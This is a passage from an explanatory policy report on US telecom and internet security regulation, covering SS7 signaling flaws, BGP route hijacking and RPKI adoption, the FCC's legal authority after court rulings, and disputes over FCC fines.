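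Carriers also have a good reason not to publish test results, because a list of the requests that get past a carrier's firewall would be very useful to an attacker. But that reason doesn't justify withholding the results from the FCC. The FCC already keeps outage reports confidential, and its 2024 notice let carriers request confidentiality for what they filed.

### The unpublished study

In June 2022, almost two years before the FCC's inquiry, independent experts completed a 111-page study for CISA, "U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022", which covered both SS7 and Diameter. They found "major structural vulnerabilities" and wrote that outsiders could easily compromise American networks from anywhere in the world, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal.

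CISA shared the unclassified study with federal agencies and some members of Congress but did not publish it. In June 2023, a year after receiving the experts' recommendations, CISA wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that it had reached no conclusions on the full impact of SS7 tracking or on "reasonably available solutions".

In 2017 Wyden and Representative Ted Lieu urged the FCC to implement CSRIC's recommendations on SS7, and in 2018 Wyden asked the agency to regulate wireless carriers. His staff read the study at CISA's office in the fall of 2023. In February 2024 he asked President Biden for minimum cybersecurity standards for carriers, and the FCC opened its inquiry the next month.

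It took until November 2026 for the public to see the study:

- **March 2024.** EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.
- **April 2025.** Wyden blocked the nominee to lead CISA until the agency released it, as explained by Wyden, in *Objection to Proceeding to the Nomination of Sean Plankey*.
- **July 2025.** The Senate passed a bill to force its release, a step that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2025) linked to years of inaction on phone security. CISA told Defense One (2025) that it intended to release the study "with proper clearance", but gave no date. In its formal answer to EPIC, CISA (2025) said it had found 111 pages and applied the act's exemptions. EPIC sued that year.
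- **November 19, 2026.** EPIC published a redacted copy that it had obtained through the lawsuit.

CISA says it did not adopt the recommendations because the study makes technical claims without the information needed to verify them. This is a fair reason for caution, but CISA had commissioned the study and could have asked the experts for their evidence. Briggs, who helped commission it, told Bloomberg that his superiors kept it secret because they feared its criticism of carriers and calls for more regulation would damage CISA's relationship with the industry. His account also warrants some caution, because he had clashed with them over the release and CISA laid him off in 2025. CISA declined to comment.

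CTIA responded that the study contains no new findings that affect the security of US networks, and that 4G and 5G networks don't use SS7. But a phone that roams onto an older network depends on SS7 again, and Diameter has many of the same flaws.

Wyden has argued that publishing the study in 2022 would have given Congress time to pass mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. Two former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers did not use SS7 to get into American networks, although one said the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. A rule limited to signaling would therefore probably not have kept them out, but a broader rule covering the known flaws they used might have done so.

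### The FCC since the inquiry

The FCC has not followed its 2024 inquiry with a rule on SS7 or Diameter. Its January 2025 ruling on interceptions might have covered some attacks through signaling, but the FCC rescinded it that November. In the same month, Wyden and Warner urged federal security officials to release the study and to press the FCC to set mandatory minimum standards.

Less than a year after signing that letter, Warner also joined Cruz in backing a weaker measure, the voluntary certification bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). None of the six tasks that the FCC gave the tenth CSRIC is specifically about SS7 or Diameter.

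### Why no rule followed

One possible reason is that phone users have no way to detect an attack through SS7. EPIC contrasts this with the theft of a phone number, where the victim's phone stops working. Someone whose text messages go to a spy may notice nothing, and so have no reason to complain or change carriers. The carrier then has little financial reason to prevent the attack.

This helps explain why customers didn't demand better protection, but it explains the FCC's inaction less well. 911 callers can't see whether 911 circuits share a single cable either, yet the FCC adopted a rule for those circuits. The FCC also knew about the signaling problem from its own council by 2017.

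The lack of an outage probably mattered more. The duty to report depends on how many minutes of service an outage could take from users. If spies tracked 10,000 phones for a year, the total would be zero because the phones would keep working. All four rules that the FCC made out of voluntary arrangements followed disasters, and tracking through SS7 never caused one. But a public shock isn't always enough, as the reversal after Salt Typhoon showed.

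The FCC also lacked data. Seven years after CSRIC's first report on SS7, the agency was still asking carriers whether anyone had tracked their customers, and it could not independently check their answers. The government had the same problem with FirstNet, the emergency workers' network built with AT&T. AT&T had commissioned audits of the network, and Wyden asked CISA and the National Security Agency to conduct their own annual audits if the Commerce Department could not share AT&T's results.

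Missing data is a good reason not to prescribe particular filters, but it doesn't explain why the FCC didn't order carriers to supply the data, as it had in 1992 and 2004 for outages. In May 2024, EPIC asked the FCC to require reports and audits of signaling security, and argued that the agency already had the legal authority to protect customers' data.

Industry influence may explain part of this. In a 2018 letter, Wyden complained that industry representatives filled the FCC working group on mobile security, according to Privacy SOS. The largest carriers later opposed audits, and Briggs's account suggests that CISA also worried about offending them. But CSRIC could not stop the FCC from requiring reports, and the FCC may have believed that its advice was working. It said so in 2020, relying largely on what the carriers had told it.

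The FCC could have tested that belief with a reporting rule, without telling carriers how to design their firewalls. Each carrier would have had to hire an outside tester every year and send the results to the FCC in confidence. The FCC could then have seen whether the large carriers' firewalls worked as well as those carriers said, and whether smaller carriers had any.

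## 2012 to 2026: internet routing security

Internet routing has the same basic weakness as SS7, because networks act on one another's messages without any built-in way to check them. But anyone can look up which networks have adopted one half of the remedy, without relying on carriers' own claims.

### How a route hijack works

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, each with its own number and run separately by an organization such as a carrier, university or bank. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbors which blocks of internet addresses it can reach. The neighbors add their own numbers to the path and pass the announcement on, until networks everywhere have a route to those addresses.

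BGP came into use in the early 1990s, when the internet had fewer than 2,000 networks, mostly academic and governmental, according to the Communications Sector Coordinating Council's *Deploying Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (2025). By 2025 the internet had more than 82,900 networks. BGP still can't verify that a network has the right to announce a block of IP addresses. In a route hijack, a network announces a block that belongs to someone else and receives traffic meant for the rightful holder. The hijacking network can discard the traffic, or read it and pass it on. A configuration mistake can have the same effect, and outsiders often can't tell a mistake from an attack.

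In 2017, traffic to and from Google, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft briefly passed through a Russian internet provider, and in another incident that year, traffic from MasterCard, Visa and other financial companies passed through a carrier that the Russian government controlled, according to the FCC's *Secure Internet Routing* (2022). Large hijacks, which affect many networks' addresses at once, happened about once or twice a month in the early 2010s and lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, according to CSRIC's *Secure BGP Deployment* (2013).

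### Signed records and checks

The main remedy is a system of digitally signed records, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). It has two halves:

- **Route Origin Authorization (ROA).** The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce it.
- **Route Origin Validation (ROV).** Other networks compare the announcements they receive with these records and reject any that conflict.

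The regional registries that hand out internet addresses vouch for the records. To check routes, a network runs a program that downloads the records, verifies them and passes the results to its routers, as *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), a study of RPKI's flaws, explains.

This example uses 203.0.113.0/24, a block of 256 addresses (203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255) that engineers reserve for documentation. Suppose the block belongs to a bank that runs network 64500, and the bank publishes a ROA allowing only that network to announce it. An attacker runs network 64510. The table shows what happens when announcements of the block reach a carrier that checks routes. The last number in each path is the network that supposedly holds the block.

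| Announcement | Path | Result of the check | Carrier's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank announces its block | 64500 | Valid | Accepts |
| The attacker announces the block as its own | 64510 | Invalid | Rejects |
| The attacker claims to have a direct link to the bank | 64510, 64500 | Valid | Accepts |
| The attacker announces the block as its own, and the bank has no ROA | 64510 | Not found | Accepts |

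In the third row, the attacker has forged the rightful origin. The check covers only the block and the last number in the path, and both match the bank's ROA. The forged path is one step longer than a direct route from the attacker, and BGP usually selects shorter paths, so many networks will keep using the bank's real route. Networks closer to the attacker may switch to the false one.

In the last row, the carrier accepts a false route because it has no ROA to check the route against. If it rejected every route without a ROA, its customers would be unable to reach a large part of the internet.

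A newer kind of record, the Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), is meant to expose forged paths. The bank would publish an ASPA listing the carriers that connect it to the rest of the internet. A network that checked the path against this list could then see that 64510 is not on it.

### Who gains from checking

When a carrier rejects a false route to a bank, it mostly protects the bank and people who would otherwise have sent their passwords to the attacker. Some of those people are the carrier's own customers, but they will probably never learn that it protected them.

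A carrier's customers are much more likely to notice if the route check goes wrong. Suppose a bank makes a mistake in its ROA that makes its real route appear invalid. The carrier's customers can no longer reach the bank, while customers of a rival that doesn't check routes still can. The carrier will get the complaints, even though the bank made the mistake.

Attackers can also exploit the checks. On January 3, 2024, a hacker used the stolen password "ripeadmin" to log in to Orange España's account at the European address registry. The hacker changed the company's records so that many of its routes became invalid. Networks that checked routes rejected the invalid ones, causing an outage that, according to the network monitoring company Kentik (2025), would not have been possible without the checks.

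Publishing ROAs is less risky than checking them, and it protects the publisher's own addresses. *Routing security in APAC* (2026), by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, found that operators worldwide tend to publish ROAs first and put off checking, partly for fear of dropping legitimate traffic. But the earliest adopters of either practice benefit least, because a ROA protects nobody unless other networks check it, and checking achieves little if few networks have published ROAs.

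The problem is easier to solve if large carriers act first. A carrier that sells connections to smaller networks can reject false routes before they reach those networks, so not every small provider has to run its own checks.

### The pledges of 2012

In August 2011 the FCC asked the third CSRIC for a routing security framework that internet providers could choose to adopt. On March 22, 2012, the council unanimously approved voluntary recommendations on three threats:

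- **Botnets.** These are groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely. An Anti-Bot Code of Conduct, described in CSRIC's *Working Group 7 Final Report* (2012), asked providers to educate customers, detect infections, notify the people affected, help them remove the infection and work with other companies.
- **Domain name fraud.** Providers should begin using DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the records that convert website names into internet addresses.
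- **Route hijacking.** An FCC fact sheet issued before the vote urged providers to support the development of secure routing standards and "plan to implement them when they are ready".

AT&T, CenturyLink, Comcast, Cox, Sprint, Time Warner Cable and Verizon agreed to carry out the recommendations, according to Next TV's *ISPs Agree to Voluntary Cybersecurity Regime*. On routing, they committed to very little that anyone could check, since a company could say for years that the standards were not ready. Some vagueness was unavoidable, because engineers had published RPKI's founding standard only that year.

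In its final report in March 2013, the routing group advised networks to begin publishing ROAs, and to use other networks' records at first only as one of several clues to a suspicious route. It advised them to reject invalid routes automatically only after becoming "highly confident" that the data was reliable and timely. The group set no dates, because threats would change and operators had little experience with the system. It also considered it critically important for each network to keep its autonomy. One member, the carrier Level 3, disagreed with the overall balance of the recommendations.

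This caution was reasonable because errors in the new system could cut off legitimate traffic. But the advice set no deadline or test of readiness, so a carrier could follow it indefinitely without ever rejecting a false route.

In July 2014, more than two years after leading providers had publicly committed to the recommendations, the FCC (2014) said it had not received enough information for "a meaningful understanding" of how well they worked. It asked what progress companies had made, what had succeeded, what obstacles they had faced, whether they planned full implementation, and how effective the measures or any alternatives were. It also asked about filters that stop attackers from disguising where their traffic comes from. Companies could answer in confidence.

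One reply was *Comments on Implementation of CSRIC III Cybersecurity Best Practices* (2014) from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse. The group had pooled confidential figures from providers with up to 43.5 million subscribers in Europe and North America. In each quarter of 2012 and 2013, the providers found infections among 0.7 to 1.3 percent of subscribers and notified at least 94 percent of those affected.

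These figures measured what providers did, so they were more useful than the councils' surveys, which relied on providers to report whether they followed a practice. But the figures didn't show which providers did well, or whether customers read the notices and removed the infections. The reply included no figures on routing.

### The 2022 inquiry

The sixth CSRIC returned to routing in 2019 and recommended route checks, registration of addresses, and participation in Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary program that the nonprofit Internet Society had started. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later pointed out to the FCC that the council had not called for regulation (NTIA 2022).

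On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FCC opened an inquiry into routing security. It said many networks remained vulnerable because they had not adopted the voluntary measures. As evidence, it noted that roughly 750 of the internet's 72,635 networks, about 1 percent, belonged to MANRS. That figure understates adoption, because networks outside MANRS can also publish ROAs and check routes.

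About 40 organizations commented. A law firm's summary, *Tech Stakeholders Help FCC Consider Internet Security* (2022), concluded from the comments that the FCC should go slow and let promising work continue.

### The 2024 proposal

On June 6, 2024, the commissioners voted unanimously to propose a reporting rule, which the FCC (2024) announced the same day. Brendan Carr, who became chairman the next year, was among those who voted for it. The details are in the FCC's *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing* (2024):

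| Providers | Security plan | Progress data |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, Altice USA, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Telephone & Data Systems, Verizon | File with the FCC in confidence, and update each year | File every quarter, for publication company by company |
| Other broadband providers | Write and update each year, and show the FCC on request | None |

The quarterly data would show which of a company's announced blocks had ROAs. After its first plan, a large provider could stop filing plans if ROAs covered at least 90 percent of the routes it announced for addresses under its control. The proposal did not require any company to publish a ROA or reject a false route. Like the outage rule of the 1990s, it would have made companies report on voluntary practices. The FCC said it might set goals and deadlines later if progress was too slow.

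The FCC argued that it needed reports from the companies because public data was incomplete. Large providers hold addresses under many registered names, which can change at any time, so outsiders can't reliably add up each provider's coverage. There is also no public source that fully measures which networks check routes. The agency expected the reports to cost little, since providers should already have the data.

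Security agencies viewed the FCC's proposal more favorably than the industry did. The FCC called it consistent with earlier comments from the Defense Department, the Justice Department and CISA. Communications Daily (2024) reported that NTIA said the Biden administration supported "narrowly constructed" reporting requirements. NTIA also wanted the FCC to preserve the existing system of internet governance, in which companies, engineers and others agree on standards in open bodies.

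The trade association USTelecom objected that the proposal would "require attorneys to drive cybersecurity prioritization" instead of engineers. This is a reasonable worry about the plans. The FCC wanted a corporate officer to vouch for them and said that general statements about managing risk would not be enough, so lawyers would probably review every sentence. The objection is weaker for the quarterly data, because providers can list which address blocks have ROAs without changing their priorities.

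A technical objection is that the proposal measured only part of the problem. As a law firm noted on JD Supra, a complete remedy has to validate the path as well as the origin. A provider could publish ROAs for all its addresses and still be vulnerable to the forged path in the example above. The proposal also applied only to broadband providers, although some of the least protected addresses belonged to the federal government. By one measurement the FCC cited, valid ROAs covered less than 1 percent of traffic from federal networks, compared with 36 percent of traffic from other American networks.

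The proposal also had a legal weakness. It relied mainly on the FCC's 2024 ruling that broadband is a telecommunications service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Reporting and Other Obligations To Secure Routing of Internet Traffic* (2024). A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in January 2025. The FCC has neither adopted the proposal nor formally dropped it. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published that August, classes the proposal as a long-term action and lists a September 2024 public notice as the last step and the next step as "undetermined".

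### Measured adoption

Adoption figures depend on whether they count networks, addresses or routes (the blocks of addresses that networks announce). The routes in this table use either IPv4, the older and still more common kind of internet address, or IPv6, its successor.

| Date | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US networks that publish ROAs | 38% |
| May 2024 | IPv4 routes worldwide with a ROA | Just over 50% |
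| July 2026 | IPv4 routes worldwide with a ROA | 65.6% |
| July 2026 | IPv6 routes worldwide with a ROA | 73.5% |
| July 2026 | All routes worldwide with a ROA | 67.2% |
| July 2026 | Networks worldwide with an ASPA record | 2.5% |

The American figure comes from the FCC's proposal. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that a majority of IPv4 routes first had ROAs on May 1, 2024. The 2026 figures come from Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026), which used a snapshot by the network operator Hurricane Electric.

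Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found that the share of internet address space with ROAs had grown to 2.5 to 3 times its 2019 level by 2025. The number of covered addresses rose by 10 percent in 2025, about as fast as the year before, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). The share of routes covered can fall even while adoption grows. Between June 29 and July 26, 2026, networks added about 15,000 covered routes, but the total number of routes rose by 29,000, so the share fell from 67.4 to 67.2 percent.

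ASPA is at a much earlier stage. The number of networks that had published a record rose from 87 at the start of 2025 to 556 a year later, according to a post on NANOG (2026), a mailing list for network operators.

The spread of route checks is harder to measure, because networks do not have to disclose that they reject invalid routes. One way to measure it is to announce invalid routes on purpose and see how many networks they reach. In Kentik's comparison, invalid test routes reached fewer networks over time while valid ones reached more, so checking has evidently spread. In February 2026 Sparkle, one of the large carriers that connect other networks around the world, began rejecting invalid routes. Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom already did so, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* (2026).

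The quarterly reports would have given comparable figures for each large American provider. Because the FCC has not adopted the rule, it has no such figures for 2026, and the national figure of 38 percent can't show whether Verizon is ahead of Comcast.

### What drove the growth

The prospect of an FCC rule was probably not the main cause of the growth. Much of the growth since 2019 came before the 2024 proposal, and some of it came before the 2022 inquiry. Covered addresses grew about as much in 2025 as in 2024, even though the court had by then removed the proposal's main legal basis. However, these figures are worldwide and could hide a change among American providers.

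The FCC also has no authority over most of the world's networks, and some of the fastest growth happened abroad. In Southeast Asia, the share of IPv4 address space with valid ROAs rose about 12 percentage points in a year, to 92 percent, according to APNIC slides (2026). Kentik reported that Chinese networks published ROAs for the vast majority of their routes within weeks. A change this fast looks more like a coordinated decision than thousands of separate ones, but it was not a response to American regulation.

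Voluntary effort explains more of the growth. Engineers developed the standards, registries made the records easier to publish, and some large carriers began checking routes without an FCC rule requiring it. In 2024, ROAs covered 71 percent of MANRS participants, compared with about half of IPv4 routes worldwide, but careful networks may be more likely to join MANRS, which could explain the difference.

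There is little direct evidence of customer pressure. The internet company Cloudflare runs a public website that lists which networks check routes, and businesses can consult it when choosing a provider, but few customers are likely to know they have this choice. Pressure from other networks is more plausible. As more large carriers reject invalid routes, a ROA gives its publisher more protection, and a mistake in one does more harm if left uncorrected.

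In the United States, government attention did produce a common guide, a playbook that the industry wrote in response to the White House's September 2024 plan for improving routing security. The Communications Sector Coordinating Council filed it with the FCC in May 2025. Seven of the nine providers named in the FCC's proposal contributed, as did the Internet Society. The playbook advises organizations to list their internet addresses, decide which matter most, publish ROAs for those first and make sure that their providers check routes. It says most major network providers already treat RPKI as a high priority, while other organizations give it less attention than threats such as ransomware and phishing. Following the playbook is voluntary, and an FCC rule for broadband providers would not have covered most of those other organizations.

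## 2008 to 2026: what the law lets the FCC require

The FCC's proposal on internet routing lost most of its legal support when a court ruled that broadband is not a telecommunications service. A service's classification affects which reliability and security rules the FCC can impose on it, because the Communications Act of 1934, which created the FCC, gives the agency different powers over different services. Title II of the act covers common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve the public on reasonable terms. Title III covers radio, including mobile phones, and Title VI covers cable television. Title I applies to all communication by wire or radio, but its provisions are general.

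### Where a reliability rule could come from

| Provision | What it does | Whom a reliability rule could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 | Lists the FCC's purposes, including "promoting safety of life and property" | Nobody, unless another provision supplies the power |
| Section 201(b) | Requires carriers' charges and practices to be "just and reasonable", and lets the FCC write the rules needed to ensure this | Common carriers |
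| Section 214(d) | Lets the FCC order a carrier, after a hearing, to provide "adequate facilities" | Common carriers, one proceeding at a time |
| Title III | Lets the FCC license radio in the public interest and attach conditions | Wireless and satellite companies, broadcasters |
| 911 statutes | Make 911 the national emergency number (1999), require internet telephone companies to provide it (2008), and allow rules for reliable access by people with disabilities to newer 911 networks (2010) | Companies that carry emergency calls |
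| Section 4(i) | Lets the FCC do what is "necessary in the execution of its functions" | Other companies, if the rule supports a duty that Congress gave the FCC elsewhere |

Section 201(b) is the broadest of these powers over telephone companies, but its limits are in dispute. In the Sixth Circuit's *Ohio Telecom Association v. FCC* (2025), two of three judges upheld a rule that made carriers report breaches of customers' personal data. They held that the section covers any practice directly connected to providing a communication service. The trade associations and the third judge would have limited it to practices inherent in or necessary to the service, such as setting rates.

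A rule on separate routes for 911 circuits would easily meet the majority's test. It would probably meet the narrower test too, since connecting calls is the service itself. But the panel's decision is no longer law, because the full Sixth Circuit vacated it on July 31, 2026, and agreed to rehear the case, *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*.

The FCC may not want the power it is defending. Its *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) opposed the rehearing and called the question of its authority "narrow". Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026) reported that the agency was still considering that month whether to reverse the data breach rule, in a review it had begun in September 2025.

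Wireless carriers also need licenses, so the FCC can regulate them under Title III. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted Title III as the basis for a rule requiring carriers to offer one another roaming for mobile data, even though the FCC did not then treat mobile data as a common-carrier service. The FCC could use the same authority for a rule on backup power at cell sites.

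The 911 statutes cover less, but they depend less on how the FCC classifies a service. An internet telephone company has to provide 911 under any classification, and in 2012 the FCC used that duty to justify requiring outage reports from these companies.

### Comcast, 2010

Lawyers call the power in section 4(i) "ancillary", because the FCC can use it only in support of another power. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the FCC restrict cable television, which the act did not yet mention, because cable could undermine broadcasting, which the FCC did regulate. The Comcast case tested whether the FCC could extend this power to the internet.

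In 2007 subscribers discovered that Comcast was interfering with file-sharing programs. In 2008 the FCC ruled that Comcast had violated its Internet Policy Statement, a list of principles from 2005. The FCC did not fine the company, because it had never used the statement as grounds for a fine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FCC's Authority to Regulate Net* (2010). It ordered Comcast to disclose how it would manage traffic. Comcast complied but challenged the order in the appeals court in Washington.

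Judge Tatel (2010), in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, applied a test with two conditions:

1. **Subject.** Title I has to cover the service. Comcast conceded that it did, since the internet is communication by wire.
2. **Connection.** The FCC's action has to be "reasonably ancillary" to carrying out a responsibility that Congress has given it.

The FCC failed to meet the second condition. It relied mainly on statements of policy, including the goal in section 1 of a "rapid, efficient" communication service. Tatel held that such a statement can help a court interpret a power granted elsewhere, but cannot create one. Otherwise the FCC's authority would have almost no limit. The FCC's lawyer had told the court that the same reasoning could someday support regulating the price of internet access.

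The words in section 1 about safety of life are the same kind of statement. After Comcast, the FCC can't require a broadband company to install batteries just because a network failure might endanger people. It would have to show that the batteries protect a service it regulates, for example because 911 calls cross the company's network. The same court accepted this kind of argument in 1982, when it let the FCC regulate AT&T's computer services because AT&T might otherwise have shifted their costs onto telephone customers, whose rates the FCC oversaw.

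The decision also affects the councils. In 1996, Congress told the FCC in section 256 to oversee coordinated planning among networks, and the FCC asked NRIC for advice on the subject that year. The FCC cited section 256 against Comcast, but the court found that the section's text bars the agency from using it to expand its authority, as Morgan Lewis' *D.C. Circuit Overturns FCC's Net Neutrality Enforcement Against Comcast* (2010) explains. Section 256 therefore gave the FCC a reason to consult the industry about this planning, but no new power to impose the results.

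The court did not decide whether section 201 could have supported the order, because the FCC had not made that argument in its brief.

### Verizon, 2014

In 2010 the FCC adopted rules against blocking internet traffic or discriminating among its sources, a policy known as net neutrality. It relied largely on section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which requires the agency to encourage the spread of advanced communications. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2014), the appeals court in Washington accepted that section 706 gave the FCC some power over broadband companies. But the court struck down the rules on blocking and discrimination because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had not classified as common carriers. It left in place a separate rule that made companies disclose how they manage traffic.

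A reliability rule could probably avoid the problem that defeated the 2010 rules, because requiring a company to keep spare batteries or reject false routes does not require it to carry everyone's traffic on equal terms. A reporting duty, like the one in the FCC's routing proposal, would be even less likely to be struck down, since the disclosure rule survived.

Section 706 is a weak basis for reliability rules. The FCC would have to argue that reliable networks help broadband spread, which is plausible but indirect. The FCC has also changed its position on whether the section grants it any power, saying in 1998 that it did not, in 2010 that it did, and in 2018 that it did not. The court in 2014 deferred to the FCC's reading at the time, but judges no longer defer to agencies in this way.

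### Broadband in and out of common carriage

The 1996 act defines two kinds of service. A telecommunications service transmits information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing it. An information service offers a capability for doing things with information, such as storing, processing or retrieving it. Companies are common carriers only when they provide telecommunications services.

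A telephone call is the standard example of a telecommunications service. The FCC has classified internet access both ways, as this history from the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) shows:

| FCC decision | Classification | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, internet access in general | Information | None listed |
| 2002, access over cable | Information | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
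| 2015, broadband | Telecommunications | Appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018, broadband | Information | Same court upheld it in 2019 |
| 2024, broadband | Telecommunications | Sixth Circuit overturned it in January 2025 |

The court in Washington could uphold two opposite answers because of the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

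Without deference from the courts, a reliability rule is riskier wherever the FCC depends on a disputed definition. In 2025, for example, the FCC read the wiretap-access law in two opposite ways, and a court would defer to neither reading. A rule based on section 201(b), which requires "just and reasonable" practices, should be safer, because the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress can still leave an agency room for judgment by using words such as "reasonable". A court would decide for itself whether 911 circuits fall within the section. If they do, the FCC should have some freedom to decide how far apart the routes must be.

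### The Sixth Circuit, 2025

The FCC argued that a broadband company merely carries data between its customers and other companies, such as Netflix. The Sixth Circuit answered that a service is an information service if it offers the capability to retrieve information, and that a broadband company lets its customers retrieve Netflix's videos.

The FCC objected that this reading would make telephone service an information service too, since someone who phones a friend also gets information from the other end of the line. The court replied that the act uses "information" to mean data in some stored or recorded form. In a phone call the speaker creates the words, and the company only transmits them. Voicemail does store information, but the court considered it an extra that does not change the nature of telephone service.

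Mobile broadband falls under a separate definition, which depends on a connection to "the public switched network". The court read this as the network that uses ten-digit telephone numbers, partly because Congress wrote "the" rather than "a". A mobile carrier is therefore a common carrier for its customers' calls but not for their internet use, although the same towers handle both.

According to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025), the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts. This is broadly right, but the effect on a reliability rule depends on how much telephone calls rely on what the rule covers. The FCC could still require backup power at a cell site because calls depend on it. It would have much more trouble making a broadband company check internet routes, since few calls depend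 on those checks. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect, so states may have more room to regulate.

### The dispute over fines

Even a rule with a sound legal basis does little if companies can ignore the penalty. To impose a fine, which the law calls a forfeiture, the FCC usually sends the company a notice of apparent liability, considers its written reply, and issues an order setting the amount, all without a jury.

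In 2024 the FCC fined four wireless carriers about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data: roughly $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint. The carriers had sold the data through intermediaries to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. One buyer, Securus, ran a service for law enforcement. News reports in 2018 revealed that a Missouri sheriff had used it to locate people after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant.

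The carriers paid and then challenged the fines. They relied on the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), where the Supreme Court had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing penalties for fraud in its own proceedings. In 2025 the appeals courts disagreed:

- **Fifth Circuit, AT&T.** The court threw out the fine. By the time any jury could hear the case, the FCC would already have found the facts, interpreted the law and set the punishment.
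- **Second Circuit, Verizon, and D.C. Circuit, T-Mobile and Sprint.** These courts upheld the fines, because a carrier could refuse to pay and get a jury trial if the government sued to collect.

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), but its reasoning weakens the agency's fines. The Court held that the FCC's procedure for imposing fines does not violate the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial, because a forfeiture order creates no duty to pay. A company that ignores the order owes no interest and faces no further penalty. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case to a jury, as if the FCC had found nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but dissented because he would have returned the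 money the carriers had paid in the belief that they had to.

More companies may now refuse to pay and wait to see if the government sues. Suppose the FCC fines a company $50 million, and the Justice Department sues over half of such fines and wins 70 percent of its suits. A company that refuses to pay would expect to lose $17.5 million, plus legal costs. Nobody yet knows the real odds. The department had announced no formal policy on these cases when the law firm FBT Gibbons wrote *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement*.

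Refusing to pay also has disadvantages. The carriers argued that no company wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". The FCC can't hold an unpaid order against a company in later proceedings, but it can consider the underlying facts again, and the company can dispute them again. That further review matters to a wireless carrier that regularly needs the FCC's approval for licenses.

The decision also affects how the FCC should word a rule. A jury could easily decide whether a central office had 24 hours of backup power, but would find it much harder to decide whether a company took "reasonable measures". The Supreme Court added in a footnote that companies can dispute the FCC's legal conclusions at trial as well as its factual findings, so a carrier may get another chance to argue, years after the event, that its conduct did not break the law. In the location cases, six years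 passed between the news reports and the fines, and another two before the Supreme Court ruled.

### Does weak authority explain the reliance on advice?

The FCC's record on telephone networks does not fit the idea that it relied on rules where its authority was strong and on advice where it was doubtful. Tatel described the FCC's authority over landline telephony as "express and expansive", and sections 201(b) and 214(d) were already in force when it chose to set up an advisory council in 1991. It made outage reports compulsory the next year without a new law.

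An FCC official said in 1991 that requiring carriers to cooperate further would take an act of Congress. He may have been right about mutual aid, because the Communications Act let the FCC order carriers to connect their networks but did not mention lending equipment in an emergency. That would not explain why the FCC relied on voluntary advice for software testing and backup power, which concern how a carrier runs its own network.

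Signaling security is a more recent exception. The FCC fined the four carriers under section 222 of the act, which requires them to protect customers' information, and under its own rules, which require reasonable steps to keep location data confidential. A spy who tracks a phone through SS7 obtains much the same data. The FCC so had at least a good argument that carriers must filter and test for SS7 requests that track phones, but since 2017 it has only issued advice and asked questions.

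Weak authority explains more of the FCC's reliance on voluntary measures for the internet, but not all of it. The FCC proposed its routing rule in June 2024, less than two months after it had again classified broadband as common carriage, and the proposal stalled after the Sixth Circuit's decision. The FCC had also classified broadband this way from 2015 to 2018, and a court had upheld that classification. Yet it proposed no routing rule in those years and continued to rely on voluntary cybersecurity assurances.

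The FCC seems to have nearly always needed legal authority to make a voluntary practice binding. All four times it did so, it was dealing mainly with telephone service, wireless networks or 911, where it had specific powers. Carriers disputed its authority for the failed backup-power rule, however, and no court settled the question. Congress could end the doubt about broadband by amending the act. But the FCC might still write few rules, since it long relied on advice in telephony, where it already had the power to regulate.

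## 1982 to 2026: enforced self-regulation and the regulatory pyramid

Even a regulator with ample legal power has to decide how much to leave to the companies it oversees. In 1982 John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed enforced self-regulation, a middle course between voluntary self-regulation and rules written by the state. Ten years later he and Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, made it one step in the regulatory pyramid, part of a broader theory of when regulators should persuade and when they should punish. The theory predicts that persuasion works best when companies know what will happen if they ignore it, which the FCC has seldom made clear.

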